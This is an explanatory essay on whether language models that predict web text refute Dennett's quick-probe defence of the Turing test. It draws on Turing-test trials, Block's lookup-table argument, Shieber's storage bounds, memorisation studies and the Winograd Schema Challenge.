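# Is predicting the next word of web text a cheap trick or a form of intelligence?

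## The quick-probe assumption and the challenge from language models

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine can think by whether it can converse like a human. He called this the imitation game, and it is now known as the Turing test. For the next half century no program came close to passing, and philosophers argued about what passing would show. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the question practical. They learn by predicting the next word of text, most of it from the web. They can talk about almost anything, and in controlled experiments people often fail to tell them from humans. Some observers conclude that the models are intelligent, and others that the test was easier to beat than its defenders believed and next-word prediction is the trick that beats it.

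### Turing's game and Dennett's defence of it

In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players. Turing began with a man and a woman, the man trying to pass for the woman. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the usual version today, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Turing separately forecast that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures belong to that forecast, though people often quote them as the test's pass mark. The forecast failed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the programs that competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the game,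 were still easy to detect at the end of the century.

Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. The game's appeal was that everyone could see the result. In *Turing's Brainchild*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett likened the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether the ball went through when that would otherwise be hard to judge.

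Still, a sceptic may fairly ask why success at conversation should be evidence of any other ability. Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, defended Turing against this objection. His defence depends on what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to perform indefinitely many other clearly intelligent actions. If this is true, a short conversation can test for a very large set of abilities without anyone having to test each one.

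Dennett believed the quick-probe assumption because an interrogator may ask about so many things. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee refuses a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence". Here "they" means the group, but if the reason is "because they feared violence", "they" means the committee. Grammar does not determine which is meant, so a reader has to know something about committees, parades and politics. Each new question can require this kind of knowledge about a different subject. Dennett thought that people underestimate the difficulty of the test by orders of magnitude, and that if they understood how hard it was, they would also see how unlikely it was that any computer would ever pass.

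Dennett explained the logic of a quick probe with a test for great cities, meant for a traveller who has no time to inspect them all. He would call a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional athletic contest, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua* (pike dumplings in a crayfish sauce) for lunch. These items are good evidence of greatness, though they don't constitute it, because a city that has all of them normally also has a great deal that the list leaves out.

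Dennett saw that a town could cheat on his test. The chamber of commerce of Great Falls, Montana, could hire some basketball players, a few dozen musicians and a quenelle cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. Great Falls would then pass without having become a great city. A spot check is good evidence only if nobody has arranged things just to pass it. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raises the same objection to Turing's test. It describes pupils who rehearse Mozart operas day after day. A visitor who hears them sing learns that they have some technical skill but very little about their general education. By the same reasoning, passing the Turing test would be much more impressive in an AI built to track rats across a city than in one designed from the start to pass it.

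Dennett could reply that Great Falls can cheat because the list is short and the town knows it in advance. If the visitor could make up the list on arrival and put anything on it, the town could be sure of passing only by keeping everything in stock, and it would then be a great city. This defence therefore covers only the unrestricted game, in which the interrogator, like that visitor, may ask about anything. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a notice of the essay for an early AI mailing list, reported Dennett's conclusion that the test as Turing presented it is "plenty strong if well used", along with his complaint that weakened versions were everywhere.

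### How a language model produces text

The method that now threatens the assumption is simple to describe. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, inside it. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take the words "She opened her umbrella because it had started to". A network might give these probabilities (the numbers are made up):

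| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| rain | 0.86 |
| pour | 0.05 |
| snow | 0.04 |
| hail | 0.02 |
| anything else | 0.03 |

During training, the true next word is already in the document, so nobody has to label anything. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true word. If the writer put "rain", the penalty is −ln 0.86, or about 0.15; if the writer put "hail", it is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The program then shifts every weight very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. To generate text, the software repeatedly picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the network compute new probabilities for the next token. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, repeats a common nickname for this process, "super-autocomplete".

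Pretraining applies this procedure to text on the scale of the web and produces a base model, which continues documents. Given the line "What is the capital of Finland?", a base model may well produce four more quiz questions, because on the web such a line often appears in a quiz. Developers therefore adjust the same weights further in post-training, using example dialogues of the kind they want, people's ratings of the model's answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a good score. After post-training, the model replies "Helsinki". Users and developers can also steer the finished system without changing its weights by putting written instructions, called a prompt, at the start of the conversation.

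A language model falls awkwardly between the rat-tracker and the opera pupils. Companies don't build these systems to win Turing's game, but pretraining consists of matching what people write, which is very close to the skill the game depends on.

### What happened when people played the game

Jones and Bergen ran the main controlled trials, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and a program on the other, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages.

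Two of the language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two different prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some recent news and details of the set-up. The persona prompt added instructions to behave as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included the older GPT-4o, with the minimal prompt only, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. A third study tripled the time to a fixed fifteen minutes, with 205 new participants and 396 games, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human, so pure guessing would give 50 percent.

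| Program and prompt | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it played against, and extra time did not help the interrogators in the third study. They identified ELIZA most of the time, so they were not guessing.

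Win rates in this game follow how human a player seems, which can differ greatly from how much the player can do. Over both five-minute studies, GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games with the persona prompt and 36 percent without it. The weights were the same in both cases, and a paragraph about slang and shyness did not double the model's knowledge or reasoning ability. Bergen commented in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what appearing human would take. GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, but hardly anyone would infer that the two are equally capable.

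In a later test, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people play the game in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2. There was no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. So that their own prompting skill would not affect the result, they had the model write its role prompt from the instructions that human players received. They had predicted that Finnish judges would identify the model, because Finnish is scarce in training data and the spoken language differs a good deal from the written. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small and, given the spread of scores, the judges may have been moderately better than chance, but the results give no sign that the American findings depended on English or on a short time limit.

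*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which criticises the Jones and Bergen design, cites a contrary result in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games without a time limit. Ten games against an older model are weak evidence against the later studies. The paper's proposals to quiz interrogators beforehand and pay them a bonus are more persuasive, because a judge with nothing at stake may not try very hard.

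Dennett's claim was about a test "well used", so it matters how hard the interrogators tried. In the five-minute studies, Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61 percent of games and questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or ordered the witness to ignore its previous instructions. In Finland, judges who relied on style, above all on colloquial language, were wrong more often than right. Rapaport takes from Dennett's later work a distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and most of these games were plainly friendly. Harder questions about chess or mathematics might not have helped, though, because a modern language model has to appear much less capable than it is in order to win. Among the reasons interrogators gave, one of the best predictors of a correct verdict was that the witness *lacked*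 knowledge and so had to be human.

Jones and Bergen considered whether the persona won by "cheap tricks" of vocabulary and grammar. They thought such tricks could not fully explain its success, because a winning program has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. But if interrogators judge mainly by style, a program can meet that standard through style alone.

### The dispute in outline

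Someone who holds that language models have refuted Dennett can argue as follows.

1. According to the quick-probe assumption, nothing can win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things, because no shortcut could cover every possible question.
2. Language models win the game, and they converse on almost any subject.
3. They do so by next-token prediction, which reproduces the patterns of human writing on every subject at once and does not need the abilities that lie behind the writing.
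4. So there is a general shortcut, and the assumption is false.

The defender of the assumption starts from the same performance.

1. Language models win the game, and they converse on almost any subject.
2. Nobody can predict human writing well on every subject without modelling what the writing is about: people, places, quantities, motives, arguments.
3. A system that models all this and uses the model to answer new questions has abilities that extend to indefinitely many other intelligent actions.
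4. So the winner has the abilities that Dennett said a winner must have, and the assumption stands.

Both sides can accept every figure in the table above. Rapaport notes that among people who agree that the models have passed, some infer intelligence and others deny it. The deniers follow the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man producing good Chinese replies by following rules for symbols he does not understand. More games of the same kind will not change either side's mind, since both expect the models to converse well. They disagree about the third step of the first argument and the second step of the other, which are opposite claims about what it takes to predict text.

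Dennett's assumption is about what a winner would be *able to do*, and it puts no condition on the machinery. A critic who grants that language models can do indefinitely many other intelligent things, and objects only to how they do them, is disputing the inference from such abilities to intelligence, not the quick-probe assumption. To refute the assumption, the critic needs a winner that lacks such abilities beyond conversation, as Great Falls lacks amenities beyond the orchestra and the dumplings. Philosophers had imagined such a winner before Dennett wrote. Ned Block described a machine that looks up every reply in a vast stored table.

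## Whether stored answers could explain the performance

The simplest way to hold a conversation without any other ability would be to store all the replies in advance. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes how a machine could do this. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Programmers list every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine prints the fourth sentence of a conversation that begins with A, B and C. Storing the conversations as a branching tree takes less space, because each shared opening is stored only once.

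This machine could pass any Turing test of up to an hour. Block nevertheless said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies would be the programmers' own. He also considered the objection that the list would be impossibly long. If we roughly guess that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there would be 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. The objection did not trouble him much, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Language models, however, exist, so anyone who claims that they look up their answers has to explain how so many answers could fit in them.

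### How a short conversation can rule out a table

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) granted that a machine using only stored answers is logically possible and asked whether a conversation could expose it. He took his method from theoretical computer science, where an interactive proof is an exchange of questions and answers that convinces the questioner that a claim is true, with a small, calculable chance of error.

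The first step is to infer a general ability from a sample of good answers. A program that gives sensible replies in some test conversations might have been lucky. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three of four darts land on red, the red area may still be small. If 75 of 100 do, the red area is very unlikely to cover less than half the board.

Suppose that a candidate has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions, including those that nobody ever puts to it. The tester draws k sequences at random and passes the candidate if it handles at least 75 percent of them. A candidate at the 50 percent threshold should fail about k/2 of them, so it would pass only if it failed at most half as many as expected. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, limits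 the chance of so large a deviation to e^(−μδ²/2), where μ is the expected number of failures (k/2) and δ is the proportional shortfall (1/2). The chance of a false positive is therefore below e^(−k/16).

| Conversations sampled | Upper limit on the chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 500 |
| 300 | about 1 in 140 million |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^27 |

Shieber gives 1 in 10^10 for 300 conversations, which does not follow from his formula, but the argument does not depend on that figure. The 50 and 75 percent marks are arbitrary. Other values would change the 16 in the exponent, but the chance of error would still shrink exponentially as the sample grows. The test is also fair to people, because someone who responds sensibly 99 percent of the time will almost never score below 75 percent.

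Block's machine passes this first step because it would respond sensibly to anything. The second step is about storage. A table covering only the questions in the sample could be small, but the first step has established that the candidate can handle at least half of *all* possible conversations. The number of possible conversations doubles with every additional bit of information in the conversation, so a table needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the test.

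Shieber then estimated the most storage the universe could hold. He allowed one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, the smallest scale at which physics permits any structure, and filled the accessible universe with such cubes. This gave 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 670, so a table the size of the universe could cover conversations of only about 670 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, according to a classic estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The limit is therefore about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. The result hardly depends on the physics. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, still less than five minutes of talk. In a shorter version of the argument, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate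 Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) preferred a bound of 10^120 bits from more recent physics, which would lower the limit further.

Shieber acknowledged that he had refuted Block's argument that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence, but had not shown that it is sufficient. He left open that another argument against sufficiency might succeed. Inferring that a system is intelligent because it has the capacity and does not use a giant table requires a further premise, which he did not prove.

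### What a real model can hold

For a language model, the storage limit is much tighter than the size of the universe. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can store by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried exactly 11 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The number of stored bits is therefore the total information in the strings minus the information still needed to reconstruct them with the network's help. As the training set grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

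Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If the same rate applies to it, the comparison comes out as follows (the second row assumes four characters to a token and one bit to a character):

| | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can store | 8 billion × 3.6 bits | 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes |
| Information in the training text | 15 trillion × 4 bits | 60 trillion bits, or 7.5 terabytes |

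The model has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens it trained on, so the text is about 2,000 times too large for it to store. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is an extrapolation, because the models in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million weights. It also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a best fit of about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar experiment where networks memorised random labels. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate, because the whole model takes up 32 gigabytes on disk, and even if every bit of that stored text, more than 99 percent of the training data would not fit.

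Shieber's rule also applies to this model. The base-2 logarithm of 28.8 billion is about 35, so a table of this size could cover only about 35 characters of conversation, or about seven words. A model a hundred times larger would add fewer than seven characters, little more than one word. The language models in the previous section's trials kept up sensible conversation for far longer, in Finland for half an hour or more, so they cannot have relied on a table of conversations.

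Still, 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 6,000 novels as plain text, so a model could in principle recite a great deal without storing the whole web. Morris and colleagues tested for recitation with passages of real web text, after removing all duplicates. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every passage. As it grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the models had never seen. It did not fall to zero, because some text is predictable enough to complete without having seen it before. The experiment did not test famous passages that appear in many copies on the ordinary web. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, accept that language models memorise some of their training text word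 for word, but they too conclude that the models are not literally Block's machine.

Another way to look for copying is to compare models' output with their training data. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues did this in *Beyond Memorization* (2025) for small models whose training data are public. They had the models finish stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with household objects, then searched the training data for every sequence of six consecutive words or word pieces in the output. The table below shows the share of sequences from the 7-billion-weight model OLMo that did not occur anywhere in its training data. The last column gives the same measure for the reference answers that came with each task.

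| Task | Base model | After post-training | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| Poetry | 57% | 87% | 46% |
| Practical problems | 75% | 78% | 80% |

By this measure, the models copied no more than the reference answers did, apart from some cases where they copied slightly more. New wording is easy to produce if it doesn't have to make sense, so Padmakumar and colleagues also had another language model grade the output. The base model's answers were clearly worse than the references, especially on the practical problems. The post-trained model's poetry scored about as well as the references (0.62 against 0.63), even though nearly nine in ten of its sequences were new.

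These figures are evidence against copying, but a sentence that doesn't appear in the training text can still come from a stock pattern with a name changed. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) therefore distinguishes verbatim novelty from novelty of meaning or sentence structure. The figures rule out stored sentences as the main explanation of what the models write, but they don't rule out stored patterns.

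### The questions people actually ask

The statistical step of Shieber's argument has a weak point, which he acknowledges in a footnote. The bound e^(−k/16) holds only if the tester draws the conversations uniformly and independently from all possible ones. Shieber expected real judges to do better than this, because they can choose each question based on earlier answers. A determined judge might, but most people ask a stranger about the weather, work, or their weekend. In most of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games the interrogator made small talk, and few interrogators asked anything that took knowledge or reasoning. These games mostly test common kinds of conversation, so a high score shows only that the system does well in those.

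Shieber discusses an extreme case, the "cooked demo", in which the judge deliberately keeps to topics that the program handles well. Onlookers are impressed but learn nothing about the program's general capacity. Ordinary interrogators may do the same without meaning to. People have probably written a great deal about the subjects they like to bring up in conversation, so a model trained on the web will have seen thousands of examples of each.

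Even with this clustering, the lookup table would be too large for the model to store. Suppose everything an interrogator might say falls into just 1,000 kinds of message, a figure invented for illustration. Five messages can then follow one another in 1,000^5 ways, or 10^15, and the 8-billion-weight model has only one bit for every 35,000 of them. The number of possible sequences grows more slowly than it would without clustering, but still exponentially. A program that ignored all but the latest message would need only 1,000 replies. It would make mistakes whenever the right answer depended on something said earlier, but a few extra rules could catch the most common mistakes.

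ELIZA, the old chatbot from the Turing test trials, relies on stock replies and a few simple tricks. As Block describes it, the program looks for keywords in the user's sentence and ranks them, so that "father" takes priority over "everybody", and it has stock replies for each. It also changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you". If the user mentions "my boyfriend", it stores the sentence and brings the boyfriend up again later, when it finds no keyword. ELIZA has only about two hundred lines of code, so it can't be a table of all conversations, and nobody would call it a mind. Block suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small number of conversation trees with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. He thought the tricks would only postpone the exponential growth in the number of stored conversations, but that this might be enough for a test of reasonable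 length.

Shieber's argument does not rule out such a hybrid. Its second step excludes programs that need exponential storage, but a hybrid, like any language model, needs little storage, which a tester can confirm from the file size. The argument then depends on its first step, where the candidate has to show a *general* capacity. This requires questions drawn from the full range of possible questions. If they cluster, a compact method that works only for that cluster will also pass. Millière and Buckner describe a modern version of this suspicion, on which language models succeed on cases that resemble their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. This view is compatible with all the figures about storage.

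### McDermott on tricks and tables

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), objects to how philosophers have used the imaginary table. McDermott thought it had persuaded them that intelligence is easy to fake, and that they then assumed without argument that some bundle of clever shortcuts could do the same job in a reasonable amount of space. He therefore insisted that anyone who uses Block's example must stick to the full table. He estimated that even if the judge can type at most 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, a single turn has about 10^367 possible inputs, and the tree for an hour's conversation has at least 10^17,500 branching points.

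One of McDermott's examples shows what it takes to shrink the tree. The judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A full table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. A programmer can merge these branches into one by storing the name and printing it when the judge asks. This is a tiny reduction against 10^17,500, but it already gives the program something that resembles a memory. To shrink the tree further, the programmer would have to deal with how grammar relates to meaning, how to represent knowledge, and how people move from topic to topic. McDermott argued that this would be serious research in artificial intelligence, not just adding tricks to a table.

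McDermott put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed to have a compact program that could pass while avoiding these problems, and he was confident in 2013 that no chatbot could pass. Compact programs have since passed. Their developers trained a network to predict text instead of coding solutions to his list of problems by hand, and something in the network's weights now handles those problems. His argument makes it hard to believe that this is just ELIZA with more rules, because the same system has to keep track of names, topics and grammar in conversations that nobody planned for. But he was thinking of programs that people write. Training can produce millions of narrow rules, more than any programmer would have the patience to write, and his argument does not settle how much of the performance such rules could explain.

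He also argued, more surprisingly, that even the full table might be intelligent. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately and is as intelligent as she is. It reads each message, updates a store of beliefs, and replies. Because the test lasts an hour, the program could receive only finitely many messages. A compiler, a program that rewrites other programs, can therefore replace the general instruction "read the message and work out a reply" with a huge list of possible messages and the reply to print for each. It can do the same for every later message until the hour ends. The result is Block's table, which has no store of beliefs. Where the original program held a belief that her husband's name is Herb, the table has only a vast number of branches on which the reply happens to be "Herb".

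Each of these changes is mechanical and leaves every reply unchanged. McDermott found no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent, and concluded that the table is just an eccentric, optimised version of the mind it came from.

This argument is not entirely convincing. Many small steps can remove a property even if no single step does, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. To fill in a branch, the compiler also has to work out what the model of Aunt Bertha would reply, which amounts to running the model. One could say that all the thinking happened during compilation and that the table only stores the results. McDermott himself does not credit a table with intelligence if actors thought up its replies in advance, and it is not obvious why replies from a simulated aunt should be different.

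McDermott starts with a compact program and expands it into a complete record of what it would say. Pretraining a language model goes in the opposite direction, from a huge but very incomplete record of what people have written to a program far too small to contain it. Many programs could fit that record about equally well. One might work something like the model of Aunt Bertha, with beliefs it updates during the conversation, and another might be an immense collection of rules like ELIZA's. The two could be the same size and give the same answers to the questions people usually ask.

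## What would count as a cheap trick

The complaint about cheap tricks predates today's language models. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2014) observed that a program can imitate intelligent behaviour well by means that seem to have little to do with intelligence. He thought the science of AI should ask what intelligent behaviour depends on and how a system can achieve it. He did not conclude that intelligence is itself a bag of tricks, or that behaviour is the wrong thing to study.

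Critics of language models use "trick" to mean at least four different things. A model may rely on surface cues that happen to correlate with the right answer. It may only interpolate between familiar cases. It may pass on the intelligence of the people who wrote its training text, or handle words without any access to what they mean. One of these could be true of a model without the others, so each needs its own test.

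### Surface cues

A pupil who has noticed that the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually correct can pass without knowing the subject. An examiner can catch her by writing questions whose longest option is wrong.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 was a test of this kind for language models. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models answered "walk", although the car has to be there, and in a follow-up test only five of 53 models were reliably right. A short distance is usually a reason to walk, so a system that follows this cue will give good advice about nearly every errand, but not about one that requires the car.

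*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the failure in seven models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, it also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that had worked out that the car must come along to the car wash would choose driving at every distance. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands. It was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount, so the errand affected the answers only as one more influence alongside distance. Six of the seven models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

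Correct answers can mislead too, because a model that always recommends driving gets the car wash question right. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny edit reverses the best answer. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, replaces an object too heavy to carry with one anyone can carry. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was needed, but also 18 percent of the time when it was not, compared with 10 percent for human raters. The rate of cautious answers when caution was needed, minus the rate when it was not, gives a score for how well the answers follow the relevant fact. The raters scored 0.87, and the ten models ranged from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the raters, since Li and colleagues also used their judgements to select the questions. Still, models that all learned by predicting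 text evidently differ a great deal in how much they rely on cues.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque had already helped design a test meant to make surface cues useless. It grew out of the sentence about the parade permit that Dennett had borrowed from Winograd. Levesque published the first version alone in 2011, and he, Davis and Morgenstern expanded it a year later in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. They presented it as an alternative to the Turing test, because free conversation gives a program too much room for jokes and evasion. The test's best-known item reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the contestant has to say which of the two objects "it" means. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

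A contestant sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any strategy that doesn't use the changed word, such as always choosing the first noun, will on average get half the answers right, which is no better than guessing. The designers also threw out pairs in which the changed word alone gave away the answer. If women stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant", a contestant can tell that "they" are not the pills without understanding the sentence. Another rejected sentence described a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so the designers used a delivery truck instead.

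"The Winograd Schema Challenge" called the remaining items "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably answer them. The paper called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could flip the answer in the parade permit item. A system that passed would very probably be doing something we would consider a sign of thinking in a person.

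The only competition took place in 2016. The best entry got 58 percent, against a pass mark of 90 percent according to Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*. Three years later the test had fallen. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history that two of the test's designers helped to write, give these scores on the standard set of 273 sentences:

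| Year | System | Extra training on pronoun problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | no | 57% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | no | 71% |
| 2019 | BERT | yes | 73% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | yes | 90% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | no | 88% |

People score about 92 percent on items from this set. BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in blanks in text, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token. A researcher can test such a model on a schema by replacing "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability.

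In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues think he turned out to be right, and that the schemas were a poor test of common sense. They cite three explanations that other researchers had offered for the high scores: lax scoring, cues that the designers had missed, and knowledge that leaked in from huge training sets.

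Some items do contain cues that the test's writers missed. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so a model could choose the roof by association alone. An outside check found 37 such items among the 273. Even if GPT-3 got all 37 right this way, it must have answered about 204 of the other 236 correctly, or 86 percent, to reach 88 percent overall. These items therefore explain very little of its score.

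Leaked answers are harder to rule out, because the schemas had been on the web for years. Levesque and colleagues had said their claim held only if nobody posted the answers. *WinoWhat* (2025) looked for leaks in WinoGrande, a much larger collection of similar items, and found that models had memorised hardly any of the items it checked. The models still did worse when the same items were reworded, so something about the original wording was helping them.

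It is also unclear what the designers meant when they said that no statistical test on a large body of text would work. A language model is such a test, so in that sense they were wrong. But statistics detailed enough to pick the trophy for "too big" and the suitcase for "too small", and to do as well on hundreds of unrelated sentences, are hard to distinguish from the knowledge they were supposed to replace. Kocijan and colleagues suggest that one way to tell is whether the ability carries over to other tasks. Someone who knows what fits into what can use the same facts to interpret a pronoun, load a van or program a robot, while a trick for pronouns would help only with the first.

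The results on this criterion are mixed. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on WinoGrande, three other common-sense tests and eight tasks that call for similar knowledge. After controlling for model size and general ability, they found that scores on the common-sense tests helped predict how well a model followed characters' false beliefs and physical events in stories, but were nearly useless for predicting how well it recognised sarcasm. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that older, specialised systems, which do badly on the schemas, beat prompted language models at working out what certain pronouns in ordinary text refer to. A model that does well on the schemas therefore won't necessarily do well even on other pronouns.

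None of this refutes the quick-probe assumption. The schemas were a single type of question, announced in advance, so it was possible to prepare for them, as Great Falls could prepare for the list. The episode weakens Dennett's supporting argument, because he too had thought that such sentences require knowledge of the world. Kocijan and colleagues now say it was a mistake to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. The same caution applies to critics, since an unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a trick.

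### Interpolation between familiar cases

Estimating the temperature at one o'clock from measurements at noon and two o'clock is interpolation. Estimating it at midnight from the same measurements is extrapolation, which is usually much less reliable. The AI researcher François Chollet told the podcaster Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that language models are "interpolative memories". In his view, training stores a vast number of patterns and small procedures, and a prompt retrieves one of them or a blend. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of asking a model to explain how to sort a list in the manner of a pirate. Few documents do this, but the answer lies between explanations of sorting and pirate talk, which are both common on the web.

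Chollet distinguishes two activities that people call reasoning. The first is finding a stored template that fits the problem and inserting the new numbers. The second is putting together a new procedure when no template fits, and he counts only this as a sign of intelligence. He designed the ARC puzzles, small grids of coloured squares with a hidden rule, to test whether a model adapts to tasks unlike anything in its training data.

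"Unlike" is surprisingly hard to define here. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a standard geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation. If each training example consists of two measurements, it can be plotted as a pin on a board, with a rubber band stretched around all the pins. A new case inside the band is interpolation, and one outside it is extrapolation. The area inside the band is called the convex hull, and the definition works for any number of measurements, or dimensions.

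Each added dimension gives a new case more ways to fall outside the hull. The case is inside only if, in every direction, including every weighted combination of the measurements, at least one training example is at least as extreme. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, enclosing a typical new point takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 670,000 for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. A large language model represents each token by thousands of numbers.

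Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect with real images. A trained network represented each image by 512 numbers. When they used only ten of those numbers, at least 90 percent of new images were inside the hull of the old ones, but with thirty, at most 14 percent were. By this definition, image recognition is almost always extrapolation, even when it is easy.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the earlier measurements used the wrong space. The hull of two training points on a circle is the straight line between them, so a new point on the arc between them is outside the hull, even though it lies between them along the circle. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image networks to eight or fewer, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, most new images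 were inside the hull of the training images. Closeness to a training example predicted the network's success on a new image better than being inside the hull did.

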